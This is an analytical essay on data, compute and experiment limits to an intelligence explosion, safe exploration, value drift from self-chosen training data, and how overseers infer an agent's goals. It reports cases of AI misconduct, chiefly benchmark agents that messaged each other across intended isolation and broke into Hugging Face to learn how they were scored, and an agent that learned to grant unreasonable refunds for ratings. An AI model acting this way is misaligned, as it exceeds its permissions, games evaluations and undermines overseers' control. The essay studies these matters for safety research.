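If the supply of human data were already a hard limit, base models should be improving more slowly. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models, going back to 2022, predicted code from the company's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of pretraining data. But code is the field where Reed agrees that data are plentiful, so the figures are weak evidence about the fields he worries about.

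On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to a post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

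Kaplan's figures show that models can improve a great deal without ever-larger training runs. They are weaker evidence about whether data limits progress, because people often use "algorithmic progress" for any gain that doesn't come from more computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of this progress might be better data. That would weaken Forethought's argument that an intelligence explosion can run on software improvements alone, since many past improvements would have come from a limited supply of human expertise. Forethought acknowledges this but replies that software progress doesn't seem to have slowed in areas where the data are already close to that limit.

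### Waiting for results

Even a system with excellent data has to wait for its experiments. Suppose a team takes one day to design an experiment and nine days to run it, and needs each result before it can design the next. A project of 20 experiments takes 200 days.

- If an AI designs each experiment instantly, the project takes 180 days, which is 1.11 times as fast.
- If the AI takes a day over each design but needs only half as many experiments, the project takes 100 days, which is twice as fast.
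- If it does both, the project takes 90 days, which is about 2.2 times as fast.

Even infinitely fast thinking would save very little time here because thinking was only a tenth of the work. The team would save much more by choosing better experiments, because each experiment it can skip also saves the time needed to run it.

The team could also run several experiments at once, but then it couldn't use the result of one to choose the next. In the earlier cable example, engineers could find the breaking load with ten tests one at a time, 62 tests in two batches or about 1,000 tests at once. If each test takes nine days and designing it takes no time, these plans take 90, 18 and 9 days. So the engineers can finish sooner by buying more equipment, but the cost rises steeply and they can't finish in less than nine days.

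### Whether researchers can replace computing power

In AI research the equipment is mostly computer chips. If AI supplied unlimited research labour but the number of chips stayed the same, would progress keep accelerating? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the computing power available for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight given to computing. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing. Suppose K stays at 1, γ is one half, and L grows from 1 to 100. If σ is 2, research effort grows about 30-fold. If σ is one half, research effort doesn't quite double, and even infinite labour would only double it.

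When σ is below 1, this model produces an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, by so much that human researchers alone would eventually cause one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Two models estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing between 2014 and 2024, as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The first counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean labour could easily replace computing. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, since those experiments become more expensive as models grow. It gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is in practice indistinguishable from zero, which would mean extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

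There are too few data to show which model is right, only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Transformer cites research finding that most R&D computing goes to producing data and internal experiments rather than final training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much over time.

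Whitfill and Wu also mention that researchers can replace computing by designing and selecting experiments more carefully, for example by learning from small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, a company could do a thousand times as many tests with the same amount of computing. They treat this reliability as fixed, but a better experimenter would increase it by learning which small results to trust.

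Some results don't carry over from small models to large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an improvement that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. In a small test, this improvement would look barely useful.

This also affects forecasts. Many models predict an explosion if r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, is above 1. Past efficiency gains may look too large because companies were also building bigger models, which they couldn't do in a software-only explosion. In September, Forethought thought this could halve r and might well prevent an explosion. In November, Davidson, who works there, argued that the error is probably small, because companies are likely to measure progress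 every few months and their models don't grow that much in between. He asks companies to publish the figures that would settle the question. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more pessimistic, estimating that limited computing power cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below 1.

A common compromise between the two estimates of σ is to multiply labour by computing, each raised to a power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Ten times as much labour makes research about 3.5 times as fast, and ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli calculates that the share falls below half once you count the extra computing power that Anthropic had reason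 to buy as its researchers became more productive. Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is compatible with his modest figures for training runs, because a company can use much of its computing for experiments.

### Taste in forecasts of an explosion

Some forecasts leave out the choice of experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models only two inputs, thinking and a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds data as a separate limit.

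The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives skill at choosing experiments a much larger role. As a commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter pointed out, the group's forecasts assume that computing power for experiments will be scarce. Its AI Futures Model multiplies the number of experiments a company runs by research taste, which is how much the company gets out of an average experiment. The number of experiments depends on computing power and coding labour. Doubling taste therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of experiments, and it requires no extra chips.

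In a model like this, progress can keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips if each software improvement raises taste by more than enough to offset the next one being harder to find. That depends on how far taste can rise. The mathematics of experimental design limits taste for a fixed set of possible experiments, so lasting growth would have to come from inventing new kinds of experiment or learning more from each result.

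Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' savings in computing time have recently grown much faster than the quality of their final results. A forecaster who measures taste by the savings will therefore predict a much faster explosion than one who measures it by the quality of the results.

### Software, biology and ageing

The balance between data, computing and waiting depends heavily on the field.

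| Field | Time for one experiment | Can many run at once? | Tightest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Hours or days for a small model | Yes, if there are enough chips | Computing power |
| Laboratory biology | About 20 hours for Ginkgo's protein reactions, and often longer with living cells or animals | Yes, hundreds to a plate | Number of rounds and laboratory capacity |
| Human ageing | Years or decades | Yes, but extra volunteers don't shorten the wait | Waiting time |

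In software, a system that chooses experiments well saves computing power, which it can immediately use to run more experiments. Better choices could therefore lead to accelerating progress more easily in software than in any other field.

In biology, where robots can test hundreds of mixtures at once, better choices of what to test help mainly by reducing the number of rounds. If a project needs six rounds, halving them saves three days when each round takes a day, but many months when each round means raising a generation of mice.

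Both sides of the data debate accept that some experiments can't be sped up. Transformer gives the example of an AI that might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow human ageing, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees about such delays. If doctors tested two drugs one after the other, picking the right one first would save 60 years, far more than any saving in software. But they could test both drugs at the same time on separate groups of volunteers, in which case a better choice would save money but no time.

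A shortcut is to measure something that changes sooner, such as a chemical in the blood that tends to rise with age. An AI could test thousands of drugs against a marker like that in a few years. But someone would first have to show that lowering the marker makes people live longer, and a new trial would take decades to do so. Records of patients doctors have already followed for most of their lives could give a partial answer much sooner. In research on ageing, a system might therefore save more time by getting access to existing data than by running new experiments.

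## What can go wrong when a system picks its own data

People who choose an AI system's data also decide which experiments are too dangerous, what the system will learn and whether the results look right. When a system collects its own data, it makes some of those decisions itself. The system might run a harmful experiment, learn from data that change its behaviour in ways nobody intended, or collect more data than people can check.

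### Experiments that do harm

A reinforcement learner normally learns that an action is bad by trying it. This works in a video game, which restarts when the player dies. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that trial and error works only if no mistake is permanent, and that most learning theory assumes no mistake is.

Suppose a laboratory system has to check that a reaction has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of exploding. It would need about 3,000 runs without an explosion for 95% confidence. But if the chance is one in 1,000, there is a 95% chance of at least one explosion in 3,000 runs. The field of safe exploration studies how an agent can learn without causing accidents like this.

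Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved an extreme version of the problem for agents guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an option that has always failed might work next time. Eventually it tries something that destroys it, unless it has already lost the ability to do so. The proof assumes that the agent can't find a way to get almost perfect rewards forever. Real systems don't need so strong a guarantee, and a language model can learn from text that some mixtures explode without having to test them. The theorem is a good reason not to aim for complete exploration, but it doesn't predict what any particular system will do.

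A more practical method is constrained exploration, which lets an agent go only where it can show in advance that it will be safe. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the example of a rover on Mars. Suppose every spot has a safety score that must not fall below 0, and the score changes by at most 2 points per metre. If the score is 6 where the rover stands, everything within 3 metres is safe. The rover can drive to any of those spots that it can also return from, and take new measurements there to extend the area known to be safe. On simulated grids and real Martian terrain data, the algorithm never entered an unsafe spot and found nearly three times as many safe spots as an older method.

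The proof guarantees that the rover will stay safe for the whole run with at least the probability the designer chooses, such as 99%. This holds only if the rover starts somewhere safe and has an exact model of where each move will take it and a correct limit on how quickly the safety score can change. If the score can drop faster than assumed, at 4 points per metre, a spot 2 metres away could be at −2, and the rover would drive onto it because the proof classed it as safe. The assumed limit fails where danger rises suddenly, as at a cliff or in a chemical mixture that is harmless until a concentration passes some threshold.

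In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw several plausible models of how a robot moves and accept only plans that are safe under all of them, so they don't need to know its movements exactly. The method worked on real robots, but its safety guarantee depends on the robot behaving regularly enough. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for learning from people's judgments, though the chance of failure it allows grows with the number of training rounds.

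An agent can also ask a more knowledgeable mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues score such an agent on its chance of completing a run without a catastrophe. This standard is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The agent can safely ask less and less often if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this idea with an agent that acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

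A system that runs experiments often learns the most from unfamiliar situations, so it would have to ask about many of the experiments it ranks highest. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, to work this way. The more information it expects from exploring, the more likely it is to let its mentor explore instead.

A person who can block actions will catch dangers that are easy to recognise. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had someone oversee an agent for four hours as it learned to play Atari games, then trained a program to imitate that person's decisions to block a move. This prevented every catastrophe when the catastrophes were simple, but they calculated that more complex environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour. *UniIntervene++* (2026) saves labour by letting a second learning program decide when to step in, while a person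 can still take over in an emergency. None of this helps with a danger the person doesn't know about. A mentor who doesn't know that a mixture is explosive will approve it, and Plaut and colleagues prove only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor.

### Data that change the learner

A system can also influence its future data without doing any obvious damage. Suppose a news recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its predictions are right 90% of the time for half of its readers and 60% of the time for the other half, for an average of 75%. If it shows articles that drive the second half away, its accuracy rises to 90%, even though its predictions for the remaining readers are no better than before.

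*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied when a learner will act to make its own future data easier to predict. Ordinary training usually hides the incentive to do this because it scores each prediction separately and ignores the effect on later data, but a common way of tuning a system can reveal it. The researchers trained 20 simulated recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This favours recommenders whose earlier choices have made their readers easier to predict. Accuracy improved faster than without this tuning, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers also changed faster.

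The experiment shows that developers can create this problem without changing the goal they set. It doesn't show how much real readers would change, because the simulated readers were built to be impressionable. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the recommenders between groups of readers so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in two very simple tests but not in the news simulation.

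A model that trains on its own choices can change itself in a similar way. Suppose half of its answers are flattering, and it is 1.2 times as likely to keep a flattering answer for training as a plain one. If each new version reproduces the mix it was trained on, 55% of answers will be flattering after one round and 86% after ten. The model uses its current preferences to select the data that shape its later ones, and the change in each round is too small to look alarming.

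Having people select the data doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which a model's outputs change users' tastes, and those tastes then decide which outputs the model trains on next. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), two image models trained partly on each other's pictures, and one model's shift towards warm colours weakened the other's cool colours.

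### Whether good behaviour would survive

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues that alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developers intend, would mostly keep working after a sudden jump in capability. He lists eight such techniques and eleven recent advances in how developers build models. He doesn't expect any of the advances to stop any of the techniques from working, though some techniques would need adjusting. He also suggests testing this by picking one technique and one advance at random and measuring whether they interfere.

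Pope considers a capability jump driven by self-chosen data riskier than one driven by AI research, because a model gets its values mainly from its data and "strange feedback loops" could lead those values away from human ones. He still thinks the risk is manageable, for two reasons. First, training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations, so the effects are fairly predictable. Second, developers already train models on an enormous variety of internet text, and today's techniques wouldn't work if many parts of that text could undermine alignment. He is less sure about the long-term effects of training models on the outputs of earlier models.

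A harmful kind of text may do little damage when it makes up a tiny share of a vast collection of internet text. This argument is weaker for a system that picks its own data, because a slight preference for that kind of text could make it a large share of what the system collects.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that Pope's evidence all comes from models of roughly similar ability, while the worry is that alignment techniques will fail in much more capable ones. He accepts that the success of current techniques is some evidence that they are robust. But he calls current alignment porous and imprecise, which he finds tolerable in today's models but would find frightening in far stronger ones. He also thinks Pope assumes the conclusion by proposing to learn about future systems from experiments on current ones. That goes a bit far, since developers would learn a great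 deal if a technique failed in small tests, though less if it passed.

Steven Byrnes worries about a different failure, one that doesn't require the system's values to change. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he imagines a designer called Ev who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have many descendants. Ev gave them a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, and tested the design in Africa at the time, where it worked. People later invented ice cream and contraception. They still have the drives Ev gave them, but they behave in ways Ev would never have predicted, because they created options that didn't exist during the test.

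An AI that keeps making discoveries would keep gaining new options. Byrnes argues that its abilities would keep pace with them, because the system can learn from a failed experiment that a belief was wrong. It can't discover through experiments that its values are wrong. Testing before release can't show that its values will remain good, since the system will go on learning afterwards.

The best reply is that people have opinions about things they can't do. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one, and a model could learn to oppose it long before it learned the biology. Byrnes grants that this works if the model is robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful, but he doubts that the motivation would last through many rounds of discovery. He also concedes that developers can watch an AI far more closely than Ev watched humanity. Neither side has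 tested its view on a system that makes open-ended discoveries by itself.

### What happens to models trained on their own data

Several experiments have tested whether training on self-made data weakens a model's safety training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared models before and after self-training. Models trained with Absolute Zero, the system that generates its own coding tasks, all became gradually less safe, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

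Agents that learned through written notes also became less safe, with no update to their weights. A coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of summarising strategies from its own work. Telling it to treat the notes as references and not as rules raised the figure to 66.9%. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then gave one customer an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned that refunds earn good ratings.

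These comparisons don't prove that letting a system choose its own data caused the harm. *SEABench* (2026) criticises the study for not ruling out chance or other causes. A fairer test would give a second copy of each model the same amount of training on data that people chose.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found much less drift. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or contempt for humanity, and repeatedly trained new models on the previous ones' outputs. The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. When the outputs were free-form documents, a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one case, a trait grew with 24 starting examples but almost disappeared with 26. Models whose traits grew often became incoherent, and one ended up answering almost entirely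 in emojis.

Traits did grow reliably when training rewarded a model for preferring its own latest outputs and each round continued from the last round's weights. This fits the flattery example, where the share of flattering answers rises only because the model favours them. If the model kept answers at random, the share would on average stay at half.

Restarting each round from the original weights mostly stopped the growth. A developer could use this as a safeguard, but a system that collects data to get steadily better has to keep what it learns, and a reset discards any learning that the new data don't preserve. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), existing defences for fine-tuning are designed for a single round on a fixed dataset, so they protect only briefly when a model keeps generating more data.

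People can still catch this kind of change by giving every version the same safety tests, and undo it by going back to an earlier version when the scores fall. The tests have to be frequent, as the refund case shows, and the system mustn't be able to train on them. Such tests would have caught the falling refusal rates Shao and colleagues measured. They would probably miss the change Byrnes describes, because people can't write a test for an option they haven't thought of.

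### Data that people can't judge

Reviewing the data before the system learns from it would be better than discovering the damage later, but there may be too much to review. Ginkgo's robots tested about 30,000 mixtures for GPT-5. A person who spent one minute checking each result would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks.

Reviewers can check a random sample instead. If 1% of the 30,000 experiments are harmful, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only ten are harmful, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults, but it will probably miss a rare one, which may be the most serious.

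The delay from human review is a problem mainly in software. If a laboratory round takes 20 hours, an hour of review adds only 5%, so a company can have someone read the plan for every physical experiment. These experiments are also where accidents are most likely to hurt people. If a simulation takes one minute and approval takes ten, review makes each run take 11 times as long, and developers will be tempted to drop it.

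Even with plenty of time, a reviewer may not understand what an experiment is for. Kriz and colleagues built a diagnosis problem in which the best first test revealed nothing about the disease, so a reviewer who judged each test separately would have rejected it. A reviewer who learns from such cases to trust odd-looking experiments will also find it harder to object to a bad one. Byrnes expects this problem to get worse. At present, people supply much of the judgment in AI-assisted research, so they see each discovery as it comes and can say what they want done about it. He thinks developers will eventually build systems that don't need people's judgment.

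Reading the data isn't always enough either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Data can also carry a trait that no reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model told to love cats wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers began to favour cats too.

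Nief and colleagues found that this effect is fragile. It appeared only when they used LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights, and not when they updated all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. So the effect is probably a minor danger for most systems. However, the researchers in the earlier experiment found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through an OpenAI service whose training method the company doesn't disclose.

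AI reviewers could read everything, but they need clear instructions. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. When instructed to assess the project's safety first, it refused 69% of the time, which still let through almost a third of the malicious projects.

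People can avoid much of this reviewing by limiting what the system can do. Researchers approved every sample that Liu's chemistry agent could measure, so they didn't have to understand why it chose each measurement. Limits like these work well against physical accidents, but they don't show whether the data will change the system's behaviour. They also rule out any discovery that needs an unapproved chemical.

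## What an agent's choice of experiments reveals

When an agent picks its own experiments, an observer can try to infer from its choices the agent's existing knowledge, its skill at judging experiments, and its goals. The choices depend on all three because an experiment's value depends on the decisions it could change.

### One test with three explanations

In the earlier example, a tester has 16 components, exactly one of which is faulty. Suppose an observer sees the tester begin by testing only component one. This looks like a poor way to find the fault, because testing eight together would be more informative.

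An observer can't tell from the test itself why the tester started with component number one alone. The tester may not know that components can be wired together. Or the tester may know more than the observer. If the factory's records give number one a 50% chance of being the faulty component, testing it alone is the best possible start. The tester may also only want to install number one in a machine and not care about the rest.

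The observer can tell from the next move which tester it is, but only if number one works. In that case, the tester who knows only single tests goes on to number two, the expert tests the remaining 15 in groups, and the installer stops testing. If number one fails, all three stop, the first two because they have found the fault and the installer to buy a replacement.

This works only because the observer started with a short list of explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone never picks out a single combination of a goal and a way of pursuing it. A chess player who loses every game might want to win and be bad at it, or want to lose and be good at it. Watching the player in more situations doesn't settle which, and neither does preferring simple explanations, because some of those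 get the goal badly wrong. To infer the goal, the observer has to assume something about how the agent reasons that the agent's behaviour can't reveal.

### Watching people shake a box

People often make such assumptions about each other, and psychologists have measured how well they do. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, filmed 16 volunteers who had to work out what was in a closed box by shaking it. They guessed whether it held 5 coins or 15 in one round, and whether the single object inside was a sphere or a cube in the other. All 16 got both answers right.

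Another 100 people then watched pairs of silent videos, each pair showing one player in both rounds, and said which video came from which round. They were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Players often shook the box up and down to judge number and tilted it from side to side to judge shape.

In a second experiment the guessing game was harder, and only 4 of 18 players got both answers right. Observers still identified the rounds 65.9% of the time, and did better than chance even with players who got both answers wrong. An observer can therefore recognise what someone is trying to learn even when that person fails.

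Coins and a single large object move differently in a box, so observers in these two experiments might have worked out what was inside rather than what the player wanted to know. In the third experiment, the box therefore held the same 20 small cubes in both rounds, without the players' knowledge. Accuracy was 63.7%, and it stayed there in a fourth experiment that gave observers only two sentences of explanation. In the fifth, Croom and colleagues asked observers why they thought the players were shaking boxes, and 75% said the players were trying to find something out.

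The third experiment is the cleanest, and its observers were wrong more than a third of the time with only two answers to choose from. They made these errors even though they had shaken boxes themselves and could imagine what they would do. The overseer of an AI system lacks this advantage, because imagining what a person would do may be little help in guessing why a language model ran a particular simulation.

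An observer may not know that an action is an experiment. In *Learning or doing?*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2024) give the example of someone who presses on a door either to open it or to find out whether it is locked. Similarly, a software agent might open a file to use it for its task or to find out what it contains.

### Working backwards from a doctor's tests

*Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) sets out the assumptions an algorithm needs to infer the goal of someone who gathers evidence before making a decision, such as a doctor who orders tests, stops at some point and names a disease. A complication may cut the process short, and some tests make complications more likely. The doctor's goal is represented as a set of weights for how bad it is to misdiagnose each disease, how bad it is to run out of time, and how much the cost of each test matters. The algorithm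 estimates these weights from the tests, results and diagnoses.

The observer must already know how accurate and how risky each test is, and how common each disease is. The algorithm also treats the doctor's beliefs as following the laws of probability exactly, although Jarrett and van der Schaar say that real decision-makers most likely don't reason this way. It does allow for imperfect choices. The probability that the doctor takes action a is

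exp(−ρQ(a)) / Σ_b exp(−ρQ(b))

where Q(a) is the total loss to expect after action a, given the doctor's present beliefs and weights, and the sum runs over every available action b. The number ρ measures how consistently the doctor picks the best action. At ρ = 0 the doctor chooses at random.

Knowledge and goals both enter this formula through Q, and ρ is a crude measure of skill. Suppose a doctor chooses between two tests and orders the first one 73% of the time. The formula gives 73% if the first test is better by one unit of loss and ρ is 1, but also if it is better by half a unit and ρ is 2. The doctor may therefore have a strong preference and follow it carelessly, or a weak one and follow it carefully. Jarrett and van der Schaar accept that more than one set of preferences will almost always fit, so their algorithm can return a range of plausible weights with a probability for each.

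In one simulation, a doctor checked patients before surgery for conditions that could complicate it, and considered missing such a condition three times as bad as a false alarm. After 300 cases, the weights that the algorithm rated most probable matched the doctor's true ones. In another simulation, a hospital secretly favoured one of two tests for the same disease, and the algorithm detected the bias.

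A third simulation is more worrying for anyone who wants to know an agent's real goals. The simulated doctor looked only one step ahead and used a lower threshold for declaring one disease than for another. Jarrett and van der Schaar's algorithm modelled the doctor as a perfect planner, and its output implied that the doctor cared more about the first disease. This suited their purpose, which was to learn what a doctor in effect prioritises. But an overseer who took the result literally would have wrongly attributed the lower threshold to the doctor's goals, when it was part of how the doctor reasoned.

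### Watching a learner that is still exploring

The simulated doctors already knew how their tests worked. If an agent is still learning, an observer can also get clues from when it gives up on something.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, usually an expert's. An expert who always picks the best of five options shows which one is best but not how much worse the others are. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) study a learner before it becomes an expert. Their learner plays a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with different average payouts. The observer knows the learner's algorithm and sees which machine it plays each time, but never sees a payout.

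One such algorithm plays all the machines in turn and drops a machine once its average falls too far behind the leader's. In a run of T rounds, after n plays of each machine, "too far" means

2 × √(2 log T / n)

where log is the natural logarithm. An observer who sees when the learner drops a machine can therefore calculate roughly how bad the machine looked. Take a run of 10,000 rounds with payouts between 0 and 1. If the learner drops a machine after 200 plays, the machine pays about 0.61 less than the best one. If the learner drops it after 800 plays, it pays about 0.30 less. An observer who doesn't know the constants in the formula can still tell that the first machine is twice as far behind.

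Guo and colleagues proved that no observer's error can shrink faster than about 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner tried the machine, and that their method comes close to this limit. Someone who saw every payout would do only slightly better. Keeping the results secret therefore protects very little if the observer knows the algorithm and can watch the choices. Guo and colleagues also tested the method on 20 ways of charging a battery, using data that combined real experiments and physical simulations. The estimates of battery lifetime improved as the observer watched longer.

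An observer learns more from additional exploration only if the learner reacts to what it finds. If a learner plays machines at random for a fixed number of rounds and then sticks with the winner, the observer learns which machine won but not how much the machines differed. A robot working through a fixed list of experiments reveals just as little. An agent could use a fixed list to hide what it was learning, but it would lose the efficiency of choosing each experiment based on the results of the last.

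This method estimates what the machines really pay. An overseer may care more about what the agent believes, especially where the agent is wrong. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, recover the learner's own estimates without knowing its exact algorithm. They assume that it picks machines at random, with probabilities that depend on how good each machine looks to it and how unsure it is about that machine. If the observer knows how uncertain the learner was at the start and how noisy the payouts are, the observer can calculate its current uncertainty from the number of times it has played each machine. The observer can then infer the learner's estimate of each machine from the probabilities.

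The method works only while the learner is undecided. A learner that plays one machine 99.9% of the time behaves almost identically whether it rates the others slightly worse or much worse. The observer also has to know how likely the learner was to pick each machine at a given moment. In one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues estimated this by having the learner keep its strategy fixed for 500 to 2,000 plays at a time and counting its choices. Liu's chemistry agent had only 28 reactions to measure, too few to estimate its choice probabilities this way.

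Related methods require different information about the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers the reward from how a learner's policy, its rule for acting, changes with each update. The observer needs the policy's parameters after every update, which a developer may have saved but an outside inspector usually can't get. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only the learner's actions and the situations it was in, but assumes that the learning rate is small and known to the observer. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) estimates how an agent's beliefs change over time.

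### How much one suspicious act should count

All these algorithms deal with learners whose options someone can list. Nobody can write a complete list for a language model with a computer and an internet connection. An overseer can still estimate how likely an act would be under each explanation and combine the estimates using Bayes' rule.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of agents aim to learn more about how their work is graded than their tasks require. Half of these agents open the grading code, as do 2% of the others. Among 10,000 agents, 100 have the aim and 50 of them open the code. Of the other 9,900, 198 open it. So about 20% of the agents that open the code (50 of 248) have the aim.

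One such act makes the aim 20 times as likely, but the agent still probably lacks it, because agents without the aim are so much more common. Suppose the agent also does a second thing, which has the same two probabilities and is independent of the first both among agents with the aim and among those without it. Of the 50 agents with the aim that did the first thing, 25 also do the second, as do about four of the 198 without it. The chance that an agent that does both has the aim is therefore about 86%.

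That jump depends entirely on the two acts being independent. If the second act is opening the same file again, and the file is so long that all 248 agents have to open it twice to read it, the chance that an agent has the aim stays at 20%. In an intermediate case, three-quarters of the agents with the aim come back to the file, and so do half of the others, perhaps because an error message mentions it. That leaves on average 37.5 agents with the aim and 99 without it, so the chance is about 27%, whereas an overseer who treated the two acts as independent would report 86%.

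The figure of 0.02 needs as much care. It has to cover every innocent reason for opening the grading code, such as looking for a bug without knowing what the file contains. If ordinary agents open the file 10% of the time, opening it once raises the chance only to about 5%, and opening it a second time, independently, raises it to 20%. An overseer can measure this rate only by watching agents whose aims are already fairly clear.

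### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to infer the aims of hundreds of agents at once. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's account in Fortune (2026), the agents had correctly guessed that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test. The natural conclusion was that they broke in to steal the answers.

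Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reached a different conclusion. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to understand how the test was scored.

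What the agents knew explains why. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and many were already very confident of this. They had also worked out the test's expected final answers, so an answer key was of little use to them. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained improperly, so information about the scorer looked useful.

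That belief was wrong. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer didn't review the transcripts, and the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had. An observer who assumed the agents knew how the test worked would have seen no reason for them to study the scorer, and might well have concluded that their goal was theft. The investigators had to find out what the agents believed before they could correctly identify the agents' goal.

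An agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs used in the test, and it assigned other agents to look for a link. They found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that only wanted the answers would have had no reason to stop there. Other agents accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks to learn something for the group, which suggests that they valued the information for reasons beyond their own scores.

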